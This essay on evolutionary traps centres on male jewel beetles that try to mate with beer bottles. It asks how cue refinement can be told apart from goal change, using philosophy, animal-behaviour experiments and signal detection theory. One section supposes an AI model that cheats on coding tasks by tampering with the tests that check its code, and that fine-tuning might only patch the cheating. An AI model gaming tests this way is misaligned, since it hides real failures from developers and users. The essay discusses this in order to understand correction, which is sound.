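# Escaping a trap by reading the cue better or by changing the goal

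## What an evolutionary trap is and the ways out of one

An evolutionary trap is a situation where a formerly reliable cue now leads an animal to choose a harmful option, often over a better one. A cue is a feature, such as a taste, smell or shape, that an animal responds to as a sign of something else. Animals need cues because, when they make a choice, they often cannot directly perceive what will affect their survival and breeding. Natural selection has favoured responses to cues that used to accompany good results, but when people change a landscape quickly, responding to the same cue can have different results. Biologists have studied the animals that fall into these traps, mostly out of concern for their conservation, but they know less about the animals that escape and what has changed in them.

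In September 1981 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz were looking for insects near Dongara, in Western Australia, when they found male jewel beetles trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. Discovering this trap won them an Ig Nobel prize, an award for research that makes people laugh and then think. Males of this species fly a metre or two above the ground in search of females, which are flightless, larger than the males, golden brown and covered in small dimples. The squat bottles of the time, known as stubbies, were also golden brown, with a band of small bumps near the base. Gwynne and Rentz set four of them on open ground. According to counts from their 1983 paper, quoted in WGBH's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013), two bottles attracted beetles within half an hour, six males mounted the bottles in all, and none left until the researchers removed it. A passage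 reprinted in Crew's *Australia’s beer-loving jewel beetle* describes one male holding on while ants bit his genitals, and a dead male covered in ants about an inch from the same bottle. Rentz later recalled on the blog Bunyipco (2011) that they had also put out bottles of other colours, sizes and shapes, but the beetles went only to the one type.

The cue is the bottle's colour and bumps, and the response is the male landing on it, gripping it and trying to mate. The response comes from a drive, which is an animal's motivation towards a kind of outcome, such as feeding, mating or egg-laying. Many different cues can set off the same drive. The goal is what the drive aims at, in this case mating, and it shows in what an animal pursues across different cues and settings. These terms don't imply that a beetle has thoughts about females. They distinguish the cue from the goal, because the two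 normally go together but don't when the male finds a bottle. The drive isn't at fault, since a male without it would leave no offspring. The male is trapped because brown, bumpy objects are no longer reliably females.

### What counts as a trap

The term comes from *Ecological and evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman, 2002). In that paper, an ecological trap is a poor choice of habitat based on cues that used to go with good habitat. An evolutionary trap is the broader category and covers any decision about behaviour or life history that goes wrong in this way, such as when to migrate, what to eat or what to mate with. The beetle's mistake is an evolutionary trap but not an ecological one, because it doesn't involve choosing a habitat.

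A trap can form in two ways, which Noonan explains from the 2002 paper in a university lecture, *Applied Evolutionary Ecology Part 2*. In the first, the cue stays the same but the outcome it used to predict changes. Yellow-bellied marmots come out of hibernation when the air warms, but high in the mountains warm air no longer means that the snow is about to melt. In the second, something new resembles the old cue. Sea turtles, for example, swallow clear plastic that floats like a jellyfish, and the beer bottle is another trap of this kind.

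Explanations of this kind are easy to propose but hard to prove. Robertson and Hutto (2006), in *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence*, set a stricter standard for the habitat cases. An animal might judge land by how densely shrubs grow on it. If a planting scheme brings poor land up to the normal density, the animal can't tell it from good land and settles on either. Robertson and Hutto call this an equal-preference trap. If the scheme makes the shrubs denser than they would be in nature, the animal prefers the poor land. This is a severe trap, and it probably does more damage to a population because it draws animals away from places where they would have done well.

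To demonstrate a severe trap, a researcher has to show that individuals prefer one habitat to another, that survival or breeding success differs between the two, and that it is lower in the one they prefer. Most studies fail the first condition. Many researchers counted animals and took high numbers as a sign of preference, but animals can crowd into poor habitat because dominant ones keep them out of good habitat. Better evidence comes from choice experiments, or from watching which sites migrating birds fill first. Robertson and Hutto reviewed 45 papers that either claimed to show an ecological trap or had a reputation for showing one. Eight contained a reasonable measure of preference, and five met all three conditions.

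One of the strongest of the five involved mayflies. They find water by the horizontally polarised light its surface reflects. Some asphalt polarises light the same way, and so evenly that a road can attract mayflies more than a pond or stream does. They lay their eggs on the road, and all the eggs die. The one equal-preference trap among the five involved chestnut-collared longspurs, a grassland bird. Males arrived at the same time in native vegetation and in stands of a non-native plant, and females began laying at the same time in both, but the birds raised fewer young among the non-native plants.

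The count has risen since. Robertson and Blumstein (2019), in *How to disarm an evolutionary trap*, searched 594 papers and found 43 that clearly demonstrated a trap in species with an assessed conservation status, covering 100 species in all. They also specify that a better option must be available. An animal that takes a bad option because it has no other is not in a trap.

By these standards, the beetle case is a little weaker than its fame suggests. The bottles clearly harm the males. Robertson and Blumstein write that males mobbed the bottles and ignored fertile females nearby, but the trials Rentz describes compared bottles with other bottles, not with live females. We are therefore less certain how strongly a male would prefer a bottle to a female when he can see both than how firmly he holds on to a bottle.

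### Two ways to stop falling for the lure

Suppose that, after some generations, male beetles fly past brown bottles without landing. Two quite different changes could explain this.

Males that no longer pursue bottles might still pursue females as eagerly as before but have become better at recognising them. Perhaps they now need a finer pattern of dimples, or a smell as well as a colour. This is cue refinement, in which an animal escapes the trap by responding to a narrower or different set of cues while its goal stays the same. Alternatively, the males might have changed what they pursue or how strongly they pursue it. A male with a weaker drive to mate would pass up bottles, but also some females. This is goal change, which differs from cue refinement in that it affects responses across cues, not only to the original lure.

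The usual account of how a population evolves its way out of a trap covers only cue refinement. Noonan's lecture describes two evolved solutions. The range of the cue that triggers the behaviour can shift, so that marmots wait for warmer air before they emerge. Or the animals can come to use other cues, as birds might if temperature stopped being a good guide to when to migrate. In both solutions the animal's goal stays the same. Changes of goal may be missing from the account because they are rare, or because nobody has looked very hard for them. To find out which, biologists would need to understand the sensory and cognitive mechanisms behind traps, and Robertson and Chalfoun (2016), in *Evolutionary traps as keys to understanding behavioral maladaptation*, judged that this understanding was still poor.

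Knowing whether a population escaped by evolution or by learning doesn't help much in telling these two ways out apart, because either process could in principle improve how animals read a cue or change their goal. Robertson and Blumstein call the relative importance of evolution and learning unclear and poorly documented. Both can also fail to happen. Evolution needs useful variation in the population, a trap that isn't too deadly, and enough animals to last until selection has taken effect. Schlaepfer and colleagues warn that a population that shrinks below a critical size first may die out. If the trap covers only a small part of a species' range, selection against falling for it is weak, and Robertson and Hutto point out that such a trap could persist for a long time.

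An animal can learn to escape a trap only if it notices the cue, responds, survives the outcome and then adjusts. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* (2019) gives cases where an animal can't complete these steps. A frog that lays her eggs in a pond and leaves can't learn from the mistake if the pond dries out and the tadpoles die, because she isn't there when it happens. An animal also can't learn from its own experience if its first mistake kills it.

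An animal that escapes a trap only by refining its cue keeps its old drive at full strength, so it remains vulnerable to any new lure that appeals to that drive and gets past the new cue. How vulnerable it is depends on the cue. A male beetle that had come to insist on the right smell would be safe from anything made of glass or plastic, but one that had merely learned to avoid shiny brown objects would have little protection against other lures. An animal whose drive has weakened is protected against more kinds of lure, but it also eats less or courts fewer mates.

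How animals escape a trap matters for pest control. Robertson et al. (2017) review evolutionary traps that people set on purpose to control pests. Poisoned bait works by appealing to the drive to feed. A new recipe should work on survivors that have only come to dislike one ingredient, but it may not work on survivors that have lost some of their appetite.

An animal that escapes by reading the cue better and one that escapes because its goal has changed both ignore the original lure, so other tests are needed to tell them apart. The simplest is to offer a new lure that appeals to the same drive.

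### Exits that involve neither

A drop in deaths, or in the number of animals at a lure, can also come about with the cue and the goal both untouched. There are at least four ways for this to happen:

- The animals may tolerate the harm better, as Australian black snakes do now that poisonous cane toads have spread into their range: Pettit, Ward-Fear and Shine (2020), in *Choose your meals carefully*, list lower sensitivity to the toad's toxin among the changes in these snakes.
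- They may be less active in general, which is the likely reason why ermine moths from brightly lit towns fly to lamps less than country moths do, since Van de Schoot, Merckx and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary change in flight-to-light response in urban moths*, found that the town moths have smaller wings.
- They may meet the lure less often because they have moved their activity elsewhere, much as elk in Yellowstone shifted their grazing from open riverside to forest after wolves returned, an example that *Shifts in the foraging tactics of crocodiles following invasion by toxic prey* gives for an ordinary danger.
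- People may remove or alter the lure, as they have done on solar panels, where Robertson and Blumstein report that a white grid almost entirely stops aquatic insects from mistaking the dark surface for water.

Several of these can happen at once, along with a real change in cue or goal. The black snakes have also become less likely to try to eat a toad, and less able to swallow one big enough to kill them. A researcher who recorded only that more snakes were surviving could not tell which change was responsible.

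The jewel beetles escaped by the last of the four exits. According to WGBH, the brewers redesigned the bottle once they learned what it was doing to the beetles. But in Rentz's own account, he and Gwynne wrote to the Swan Brewing Company to suggest a change and never received an answer, and the bumps disappeared from the bottles at some later point. Whatever the reason, the glass changed, and nothing suggests that the males did. In 2015, rangers putting up road signs in Kalbarri National Park, also in Western Australia, watched dozens of male jewel beetles trying to mate with fluorescent orange safety equipment. The rangers guessed that the material reflects light much as a female's wing cases do, though nobody had yet tested what drew the males to it. Even so, the behavior is what one would expect if the cue and the drive were both unchanged since 1981.

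### The same question about AI models

A similar uncertainty arises when developers correct the behaviour of an AI system, but describing it requires a few terms. A model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a very large set of numbers that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training sets those numbers. A program runs the model on an example, scores the output, and slightly adjusts the numbers in the direction that would have improved the score, repeating this an enormous number of times. In one common form of training, the score is a reward, a number that a person, a rule or another model assigns to what the model did. Behaviour that receives a high reward becomes more likely. This doesn't imply that the model has reward as its goal, just as evolution favours beetles that leave more descendants without making descendants the beetles'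 goal.

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works, usually on a much smaller set of examples. Developers often use it to remove a bad behaviour. A patch is a correction that removes the behaviour in the cases the training covered, whether or not the goal behind it has changed. A model's goal, like an animal's, is what it pursues across different cues and settings.

Suppose a model cheats on programming tasks by tampering with the tests that check its code, and its developers fine-tune it until the cheating stops. The model's goal may have changed, or it may only have learned to recognise the situations in which cheating lowered its reward. In the second case, a new kind of task with a new shortcut could bring the cheating back.

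## How to tell a sharper cue from a changed goal

Whether an animal has refined a cue or changed its goal depends partly on how an observer describes the goal. Philosophers usually discuss this using a frog that snaps at anything small, dark and moving. Most such things around a pond are edible, so the frog gets fed. Suppose someone flicks small dark pellets past the frog, and after swallowing a few it learns to let them go by. The same change in behavior can be described in two ways. If the frog was pursuing food all along, it has refined its cue, because it now needs more than smallness, darkness and movement before it snaps. If it was pursuing small, dark, moving things, it has changed its goal, because it now passes up some of them.

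### What the frog is after

The frog is a test case for theories of content, which try to explain what a signal in a brain is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a family of theories that tie content to biological function, meaning what a part did in the past that led natural selection or learning to preserve it. Jerry Fodor objected in 1990 that function can't settle what the frog's signal is about. If all the small, dark, moving things in its habitat are flies and all the flies are small, dark and moving, snapping at small, dark, moving things is exactly as useful as snapping at flies. The problem remains even if the match is imperfect, since the frog's detector spread both because it responded to a certain look and because this response fed the frog.

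Fred Dretske held that a signal is about whatever it has the function of indicating. He illustrated the difficulty with some ocean bacteria whose tiny internal magnets line up with magnetic north, steering them down into sediment with little oxygen, where they can live. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. The signal is then wrong if its function is to indicate low oxygen, but correct if its function is to indicate the local magnetic north. Dretske proposed in 1986 that a signal is definitely about the more distant thing only if the creature can learn any number of new signs of it. By that rule, a frog that can keep learning new signs of food is after food, and learning to ignore pellets refines its cue. For a frog with one fixed detector, there is no definite answer. Critics replied that the rule seems to exclude inborn perception, and Dretske later appears to have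 dropped it as a general requirement.

Ruth Millikan instead explains a signal's meaning by looking at the system that uses it. The frog's prey-catching system spread because it fed earlier frogs, and it fed them only when the signal coincided with food. On her theory, the signal therefore means that there is frog food at that place and time. A frog that snaps at a pellet is making a mistake, which it corrects by learning to ignore pellets. Most escapes from traps would count as cue refinement on this theory, because a signal's meaning depends on what benefited the animal's ancestors.

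Karen Neander replies that selection can only favour a sensitivity that an animal actually has. The frog's visual system is sensitive to size, darkness and movement but not to nutrition, so its signal represents something small, dark and moving, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has seen correctly. If the frog's goal were to catch whatever this signal represents, learning to ignore pellets would change the goal. But Neander's theory covers perception, not motivation. A frog could see a small, dark, moving thing and snap because it wants food, and then learning to ignore pellets would again refine a cue. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that frogs have both informational and motivational states, though these are probably less distinct than ours.

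David Papineau's theory bears more directly on goals because it starts with desires. On his account, a desire is for the effect that its biological purpose is to produce. This suggests that hunger is a desire for food, but eating also leads to absorbing nutrients and then to leaving more offspring, which are useful effects too. Papineau had to add a rule to pick out food from these effects. Philosophers disagree about whether that rule works, and about the other proposals as well. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* reports that the consensus seems to be that nobody has yet offered a convincing solution.

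A story by Paul Pietroski shows why these theories are of limited use for predicting what an animal will do. He imagines colour-blind creatures called kimu, some of which gain the ability to see red through a mutation. They enjoy seeing it, so each morning they climb the nearest hill to look at the sunrise or at red flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, so the climbers survive and the mutation spreads. Millikan accepts that, on her theory, the brain state that red causes in the kimu means that there are fewer snorf this way. Pietroski thinks it plainly means red, and offers a test: if someone put up a red flag where the snorf had gathered, the kimu would hurry towards it. Millikan would also expect them to fall into this evolutionary trap, because she can say that they mistake the flag for a sign of safety. Both philosophers predict the same behaviour but disagree about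 how the kimu's history bears on what the brain state means.

To predict behaviour, we need to define a goal by what the animal does now. Nicholas Shea's theory helps with this. He calls an outcome robust if a system produces it in response to a range of inputs and under a range of conditions. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't meet this standard, but one that also closes them when the light changes just about does. We can apply the same standard to the frog's feeding. If only small, dark, moving objects set it off, calling the frog's goal "food" doesn't help us predict anything more. If the frog also finds food by smell, or learns new signs of it, "food" covers behaviour that "small, dark, moving objects" misses.

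### Why simple choice tests mislead

Even when observers agree on the goal, they can misread what an animal prefers. Singer (2020), in *Preference Provides a Plethora of Problems (Don't Panic)*, looks back on five decades of studying where checkerspot butterflies and their relatives lay their eggs. He separates the insect's preference from the plant's acceptability, which a count of eggs mixes together. He defines preference as "the set of likelihoods of accepting particular resources that are encountered", and acceptability as the set of likelihoods that particular insects will accept the plant when they meet it.

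If two plants are equally common but one grows in clumps and the other is scattered, a butterfly that would accept either will come across the scattered plant more often and lay more eggs on it. Ecologists who define preference as an item's share of the diet relative to its abundance would record a preference that the butterfly doesn't have. Similarly, animals may respond differently to the lure in an evolutionary trap because they have changed or because the lure has. When the bumps disappeared from the beer bottles, the bottles presumably became less acceptable to male beetles whose preferences had not changed.

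The usual way to test egg-laying preference is to put a female in a cage with several plants and count the eggs on each. Singer's butterflies sat on the walls of the cage. By the time a female found a plant, she was often so ready to lay that she would accept almost any plant. Some became so excited by a good plant that they ran around and laid on a different one.

Singer therefore placed each female by hand alternately on two plants. He recorded whether she tasted the plant and curled her abdomen to lay, and took her off before she could lay an egg. At first a female accepts only the plants she likes best, but she accepts more kinds as her motivation rises. How long she consistently accepts one plant and rejects the other measures the strength of her preference. To check that handling didn't distort the results, Singer and two colleagues caught wild females that were about to lay. They tossed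 a coin to decide whether to put each one back on the plant she had just accepted or on the last one she had rejected. The females strongly tended to respond as they had before.

This measure can separate the two kinds of escape. A butterfly with a weaker drive to lay would take longer to accept every plant. One that had become fussier about a particular plant would take longer to accept that plant but would accept her favourite as early as ever. A single early offer of the less favoured plant couldn't separate the two, because both butterflies would refuse it.

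Differences between individual plants also make preferences harder to interpret. Singer's group tested how *Melitaea cinxia* butterflies ranked six plants, three from each of two genera. The butterflies came from two laboratory cultures, each descended from users of a different genus. About half the butterflies in each culture ranked all three plants of their own genus first. The others mixed the two genera in their rankings, preferring particular plants regardless of genus. A researcher who tested only one plant of each kind could easily mistake a preference for a good specimen for a preference for its species.

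In tests of a related butterfly, *Euphydryas aurinia*, the group found that the insects seemed to prefer a plant that didn't grow in their habitat to randomly chosen specimens of the plants they did use. The preference disappeared when the group compared the plant with specimens on which wild females had laid eggs. A researcher studying a trap could make the same mistake by comparing the lure with a poor example of the real thing.

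Sometimes the insect and the plant both differ. Two populations of Edith's checkerspot in eastern California, at Frenchman Lake and Sonora Junction, lay their eggs on different plants. Singer's group repeatedly tested new butterflies from both sites on new pairs of *Penstemon* and *Collinsia* from each site. Butterflies from Frenchman Lake always preferred *Penstemon*, wherever the plants came from. With one exception, those from Sonora Junction preferred *Collinsia* when both plants came from their own site, but they were more likely to choose *Penstemon* when the pair came from Frenchman Lake. In further tests, butterflies from both sites found the Frenchman Lake *Penstemon* more acceptable than the Sonora Junction one. Differences between the insects and between the plants together explained the difference in diet.

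### What behaviour alone leaves open

Better experiments can correct for all of these problems, but a deeper one would remain even for an observer who knew everything an animal would ever do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) discusses this problem for AI systems that try to work out what people want by watching them, but the argument applies to any agent.

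They describe an agent with three objects. A reward function R assigns a number to each action in each situation, and represents what the agent wants. A policy π lists what the agent does in each situation. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, so that p(R) = π, and it contains all of the agent's skill, errors and biases. An observer sees only π and has to work back to both p and R. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function at all is compatible with any policy, given a suitable planner. Some of the pairs that fit are absurd, as we can see by applying them to a male beetle on a bottle:

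- The reward is zero everywhere and the planner outputs π whatever the reward is. The beetle wants nothing and simply moves as it does.
- The reward is 1 for whatever the beetle in fact does in each situation and 0 for everything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The beetle wants to mount the bottle and never makes a mistake.
- The reward is the negative of the last one and the planner picks the worst action. The beetle wants anything except what it does, and fails every time.

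A sensible pair of planner p and reward R also has an opposite pair that produces the same behaviour π. If the beetle pursues females with some competence, its behaviour fits equally well with a beetle that wants to avoid females and is incompetent to the same degree. Define −p as the planner that treats every reward as its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π.

Watching the agent in more places doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy. If the observer knew that the agent always acted optimally, watching it in enough environments would narrow down the reward. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A few extra instructions turn a policy into any of the three absurd pairs, so these are close to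 the simplest descriptions in any reasonable programming language. The mirror image is about as simple as the original. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proof, that the sensible description is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify exactly where and how badly the agent goes wrong.

Assumptions about what the agent is likely to want, or how competent it is, narrow the choice. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and think that people must share some of them, since we often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. A common one in machine learning is that agents are rational apart from random noise, so the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value. This assumption works badly for traps because a trapped animal repeats the same mistake, and an observer who expected only random errors would wrongly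 conclude, for example, that male beetles want bottles.

Biologists usually assume instead that the behaviour made sense in the environment where it evolved. This assumption lets us say that the beetle is after females. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a version of this approach for people, but object that it seems extremely difficult to carry out and wrongly assumes that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. The case of the kimu suggests that the approach could go wrong for animals too.

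The theorem covers descriptions that predict the same behavior in every situation, but the two explanations of an escape usually don't. "It has learned to avoid pellets" and "it has lost its appetite" both fit what a researcher has seen so far, but they predict different behavior in situations nobody has tried yet.

### Four tests

In a novel-stimulus test on the frog, the new lure might be a scrap of dark foam pulled past on a thread. If the frog snaps, its drive is intact and it had learned only about pellets. If it doesn't, it may have lost some appetite or learned a cue precise enough to rule out foam too, or it may be wary of anything unfamiliar. Foam may also not appeal to any frog, so the test should include frogs that never learned to avoid pellets. If they don't snap at the foam either, the test is worthless. The frogs that did learn should also get some real flies, because a frog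 with a better cue will eat as many as before, while a frog with less appetite will eat fewer.

Another test is to check whether the animal still responds to the cue in its original setting, where responding still benefits it. This is particularly useful for sensory traps, which are signals, usually a male's, that work by imitating a cue the receiver already responds to for another reason, such as finding food. Suppose females once approached males whose ornament looked like food, but now ignore the ornament. If they still go for real food that looks the same when they are feeding, their feeding drive is intact and they have come to treat the cue differently when a male displays it. If they also respond less to the food, the change is broader. To find out whether they are less hungry or just worse at noticing that kind of food, researchers also need to offer them food that looks quite different.

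A response that has disappeared in one setting can be intact in another. *Resurgence of Responding after Cessation of Response Independent Reinforcement (1980)* describes an experiment in which pigeons pecked less once food arrived whether or not they pecked. When the food stopped altogether, each bird's rate went back up to nearly 200 pecks a minute, then fell again in later sessions. Anyone who watched only while the free food was arriving might have thought the tendency to peck was gone.

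A third approach keeps the cue the same and changes either the animal's internal state, such as its hunger, or the value of what the response obtains. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them a second food that didn't depend on pressing. In one experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in another they alternated within each session. The researchers then conditioned the experimental group to dislike the food it had pressed for and the control group to dislike the other food.

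All the rats could then press the lever, but pressing it no longer produced anything. The rats with an aversion to the lever's food pressed less than the control rats, which had an aversion to the other food. Because no food came, the rats couldn't have learned during the test that pressing now led to something nasty. Having an aversion couldn't explain the difference by itself either, because later tests confirmed that the control rats' aversion was about as strong. So the difference came from what the rats had already learned about which food the lever produced, combined with how they now felt about that food. If pressing had been a fixed reaction to the sight of a lever, giving the rats an aversion to its food away from the lever should have made no difference.

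The same method could show what a trapped animal's response is for. If a frog that has come to dislike flies snaps less at small dark shapes before it tastes another fly, its snapping depends on what it expects to eat. If it snaps as often as before, the narrower description of its goal seems more plausible.

But a negative result isn't conclusive. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) trained sixteen thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever, or the reverse, for a sugar solution. Straight after drinking the solution, half the rats received an injection that made them ill. The other half received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. The next day, with no sugar available, the rats injected straight away did less of the second action than the others, but just as much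 of the first. In another experiment, all the rats became ill straight after the sugar, and half of them tasted it again before the test. Those rats did less of the first action than the others, but the extra taste made no difference to the second.

Balleine and colleagues conclude that an animal changes its actions further from the reward only after it has experienced the reward's new value. A researcher who measured only the first action, in rats that hadn't tasted the sugar again, would have wrongly concluded that they valued it as much as before. Changes in hunger can mislead researchers in the same way. In earlier work the paper describes, rats that had eaten their fill cut back on the action closest to the food, but they cut back on the earlier action only if they had tried the food while full.

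If starving a frog makes it snap at pellets again, its drive is clearly still there, but it may also still tell pellets from flies. Singer's butterflies eventually accepted plants they had been rejecting, though their preferences among plants did not change. A researcher therefore has to record how much hungrier the frog must be to take a pellet than to take a fly.

The remaining test is to record from the nervous system or intervene in it. Recording can show where a change has happened. If the cells that detect the lure respond differently, but responses to other foods and the circuits that regulate appetite have not changed, the animal has refined a cue. A change in the lure's valence, meaning whether the animal processes it as attractive or repellent, also counts as refining a cue. If the senses respond as before and appetite has fallen, the goal has changed.

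An intervention can show whether the old response is still there, held back by a new restriction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions frogs with damage to the thalamus, a relay region deep in the brain, which try to catch an experimenter's hand and even their own limbs. This suggests that healthy frogs are ready to snap at far more things than they do, and that something involving the thalamus normally holds them back. If a frog learned to ignore pellets through a restriction of this kind, removing the restriction should make it snap at them again.

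Armstrong and Mindermann's problem concerns only behaviour, so evidence from inside the animal adds information, but researchers still have to interpret it. A cell that fires when a fly passes is responding to a small, dark, moving thing and also to food, and researchers can't tell from the recording alone which of these the frog is after. They still have to decide which parts of the brain to count as the goal and which as the means of pursuing it.

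### Whether the difference is only one of degree

Someone could accept all four tests and still deny that they separate two kinds of change, by pointing to an imaginary row of frogs. The first frog responds only to a single visual pattern. The second also responds to one smell, the third can learn a new sign of food, and each frog after that can learn more signs than the one before. Shea's robustness increases in small steps along the row, and there is no point at which the right description of the goal changes from "small, dark, moving things" to "food".

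Escapes can be ordered by how much the animal gives up. A frog might stop eating pellets, everything hard and round, all beetles, or nearly everything. Ignoring only pellets looks like a sharper cue and barely eating looks like a changed goal, but giving up beetles could be either. On this view, "cue" and "goal" describe the narrow and broad ends of one scale, and arguing over the middle is like arguing over how many hairs a man must lose to be bald. Some philosophers take a similar view of what the frog's perception represents. Daniel Dennett sees no problem in leaving this indeterminate, and Karl Bergman argued in 2021 that the indeterminacy is acceptable because it resembles ordinary vagueness. Bergman adds that this would explain why theorists still can't agree about the frog.

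The distinction between a sharper cue and a changed goal is useful, even if nobody can say exactly where one becomes the other, because it helps predict how a frog will respond to stimuli it has not met. A frog that has only stopped eating pellets will probably snap at the foam, and it will eat flies as readily as ever. A frog that has lost most of its appetite will ignore the foam and many of the flies. Researchers can measure how far the change extends by offering things that resemble the original lure less and less.

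The objection does limit any finding that an animal's goal is unchanged to the stimuli, settings and internal states in which someone has tested the animal. Beetles that ignore brown glass but still court females have kept their drive to mate, though their response to orange safety equipment would have to be tested separately.

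## What mathematical models predict selection will change

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of how best to act on an unreliable cue. It distinguishes two changes that would each make an animal take fewer lures. One is better discrimination, the ability to tell two stimuli apart (written as d′, pronounced "d-prime"). The other is a higher threshold, the cue strength needed to trigger a response.

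### A worked case

In a simple model, an animal comes across food items one at a time and judges each by its sweetness. Half the items are good and half are harmful, and the good ones tend to be sweeter. The sweetness of harmful items follows a bell curve centred on 0, and the sweetness of good items follows one centred on d′, both with a standard deviation of 1. If d′, the distance between the two centres, is 0, the curves coincide and the animal can't use sweetness to tell good items from harmful ones, but if it is 3, the curves barely overlap.

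The animal does best to eat everything sweeter than some threshold. At the threshold itself, the expected benefit of eating equals the expected harm:

share good × benefit × height of good curve = share harmful × cost × height of harmful curve

At sweetness x, the good curve is e^(d′x − d′²/2) times as high as the harmful one. Let B stand for (share harmful × cost) / (share good × benefit). Setting the ratio of the heights equal to B and taking logarithms gives:

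best threshold = d′/2 + ln(B)/d′

The term d′/2 is the point halfway between the two centres. The term ln(B)/d′ raises the threshold when harm outweighs benefit, and raises it further when the cue is poor.

Suppose that d′ is 1 and that the harm from a harmful item equals the benefit from a good one. Then B is 1 and the best threshold is 0.5. Now suppose the harm becomes ten times as large, as it might if someone started putting poison in the harmful items. The table compares an animal that doesn't change, one that changes only its threshold, and one that also becomes better at telling the items apart. The last column is in units of the benefit from one good item.

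| Situation | d′ | Threshold | Good items eaten | Harmful items eaten | Net gain per 100 items met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trap | 1 | 0.50 | 69% | 31% | +19 |
| Cost rises tenfold, animal unchanged | 1 | 0.50 | 69% | 31% | −120 |
| Threshold adapts | 1 | 2.80 | 3.6% | 0.25% | +0.5 |
| Threshold and discrimination both adapt | 3 | 2.27 | 77% | 1.2% | +33 |

Raising the threshold stops the losses, but the animal then eats almost nothing. With better discrimination, it eats more good food than it did before the trap.

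A researcher who offered only harmful items would get this backwards, because the animal that eats 0.25% of them would seem to have escaped more completely than the one that eats 1.2%. Offering good items as well corrects the mistake, because the researcher can then calculate d′ from the percentages of good and harmful items eaten. Each percentage corresponds to a position on a bell curve, and d′ is the distance between the two positions in standard deviations. An animal that eats 69% of good items and 31% of harmful ones has a d′ of 1, and so does an animal that eats 3.6% and 0.25%.

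Discrimination can improve within a lifetime. Hamalainen and Thorogood found in experiments that great tits which had sampled unfamiliar prey with warning colours were better at telling it from camouflaged prey, though the relationship wasn't linear. An animal that has raised its threshold to 2.80 has few chances to learn this way because it hardly eats anything.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of cost to benefit, so cutting the benefit of a good item to a tenth makes B equal to 10, just as raising the cost tenfold does. An animal that has lost most of its appetite will therefore eat the same items as one that has become much warier of poison. This is a numerical example of the general problem that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. A test with risk-free food could tell the two animals apart, because caution is then irrelevant and how hard an animal works to get the food depends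 on its appetite.

A higher threshold can come from cue refinement, if the animal has become stricter about only one cue, or from goal change, if it has lost interest in all food.

Suppose a new lure appears that is much sweeter than the old one, with values centred on 4. Only about one good item in 700 is that sweet. An animal with a threshold of 2.80 would take 88% of these lures, whether caution or a loss of appetite had raised the threshold. A weaker drive therefore offers little protection against a strong enough lure. For the animal with better discrimination, the outcome depends on how its discrimination improved. If it now checks smell as well as sweetness, a lure that smells wrong may fail however sweet it is.

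### When a weaker drive pays

Most drives serve an animal in more than one setting. Suppose the animal in the worked case also feeds in a second place, where the harmful items do no more harm than they used to. If its appetite falls to a tenth everywhere, its threshold rises to 2.80 in both places. This saves it about 120 units per 100 items where the poison is, but cuts its net gain in the second place from 19 units per 100 items to less than 2. The smaller appetite therefore leaves it better off than not changing only if it meets fewer than about seven items in the second place for every one it meets where the poison is.

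An animal that raised its threshold only for the poisoned kind of food would save the same 120 units and lose nothing elsewhere. One that learned to tell the poison apart would do even better. Selection should therefore favour reading the cue better when the drive has other uses and the animal can tell the lure from the real thing. For example, female splitfins, fish whose males display a false worm on the tail, also need their feeding drive to eat.

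If an animal can't tell the lure from food, it has no cue to refine. As d′ approaches 0 with B at 10, the best threshold rises without limit. At a d′ of 0.1, it is already about 23 standard deviations above the average harmful item. No item is ever that sweet, so the best policy is to refuse everything that looks like the lure. This amounts to a weaker drive if everything the drive aims at looks like the lure, but if the animal can recognise some of its food in another way, it can stop using that one cue and stay as hungry as before.

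This prediction assumes that selection has suitable variation to work on. Fletcher, Orrock and Robertson (2012), in *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps*, make that requirement explicit with the Price equation, a general formula for evolutionary change:

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z is a trait, w is the number of descendants an individual leaves, and a bar marks an average. The covariance is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more descendants. The last term covers differences between parents and offspring. If all the animals in a population have the same value of the trait, the covariance is zero and selection can't change the trait. So if appetite varies among the animals but the sense of taste doesn't, the population would evolve a smaller appetite even if a better sense of taste would help it more.

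Fletcher and colleagues applied the equation to simulated migratory birds choosing between two habitats. The population grew by about 7% a year in the better habitat and about 2% in the moderate one. After twenty years, either the better habitat went bad but stayed attractive, or useless land turned into bad habitat that looked good. The simulations then ran for another hundred years. The birds were more likely to go extinct when the better habitat went bad than when the same amount of new trap habitat appeared. With the better habitat gone, birds whose preference changed had only the moderate one to move to.

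Many simulated populations escaped, which in this model means they survived and no longer preferred the bad habitat on average. But Fletcher and colleagues represent each bird's preference by a single number, the probability that it would choose good habitat if both kinds were equally available, so a bird that reads the landscape better could have the same number as one that wants something different.

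### Animals that have to eat again tomorrow

The worked case treats each item as a separate decision with fixed stakes, but the value of a meal depends on how hungry the animal is, and refusing food makes it hungrier. *Predicting behavioural responses to novel organisms* (Trimmer, Ehlman and Sih, 2017) builds this into signal detection theory. It models the reverse of the poisoned food case. The animal loses by running away from a harmless newcomer, such as a tourist, that looks like a predator.

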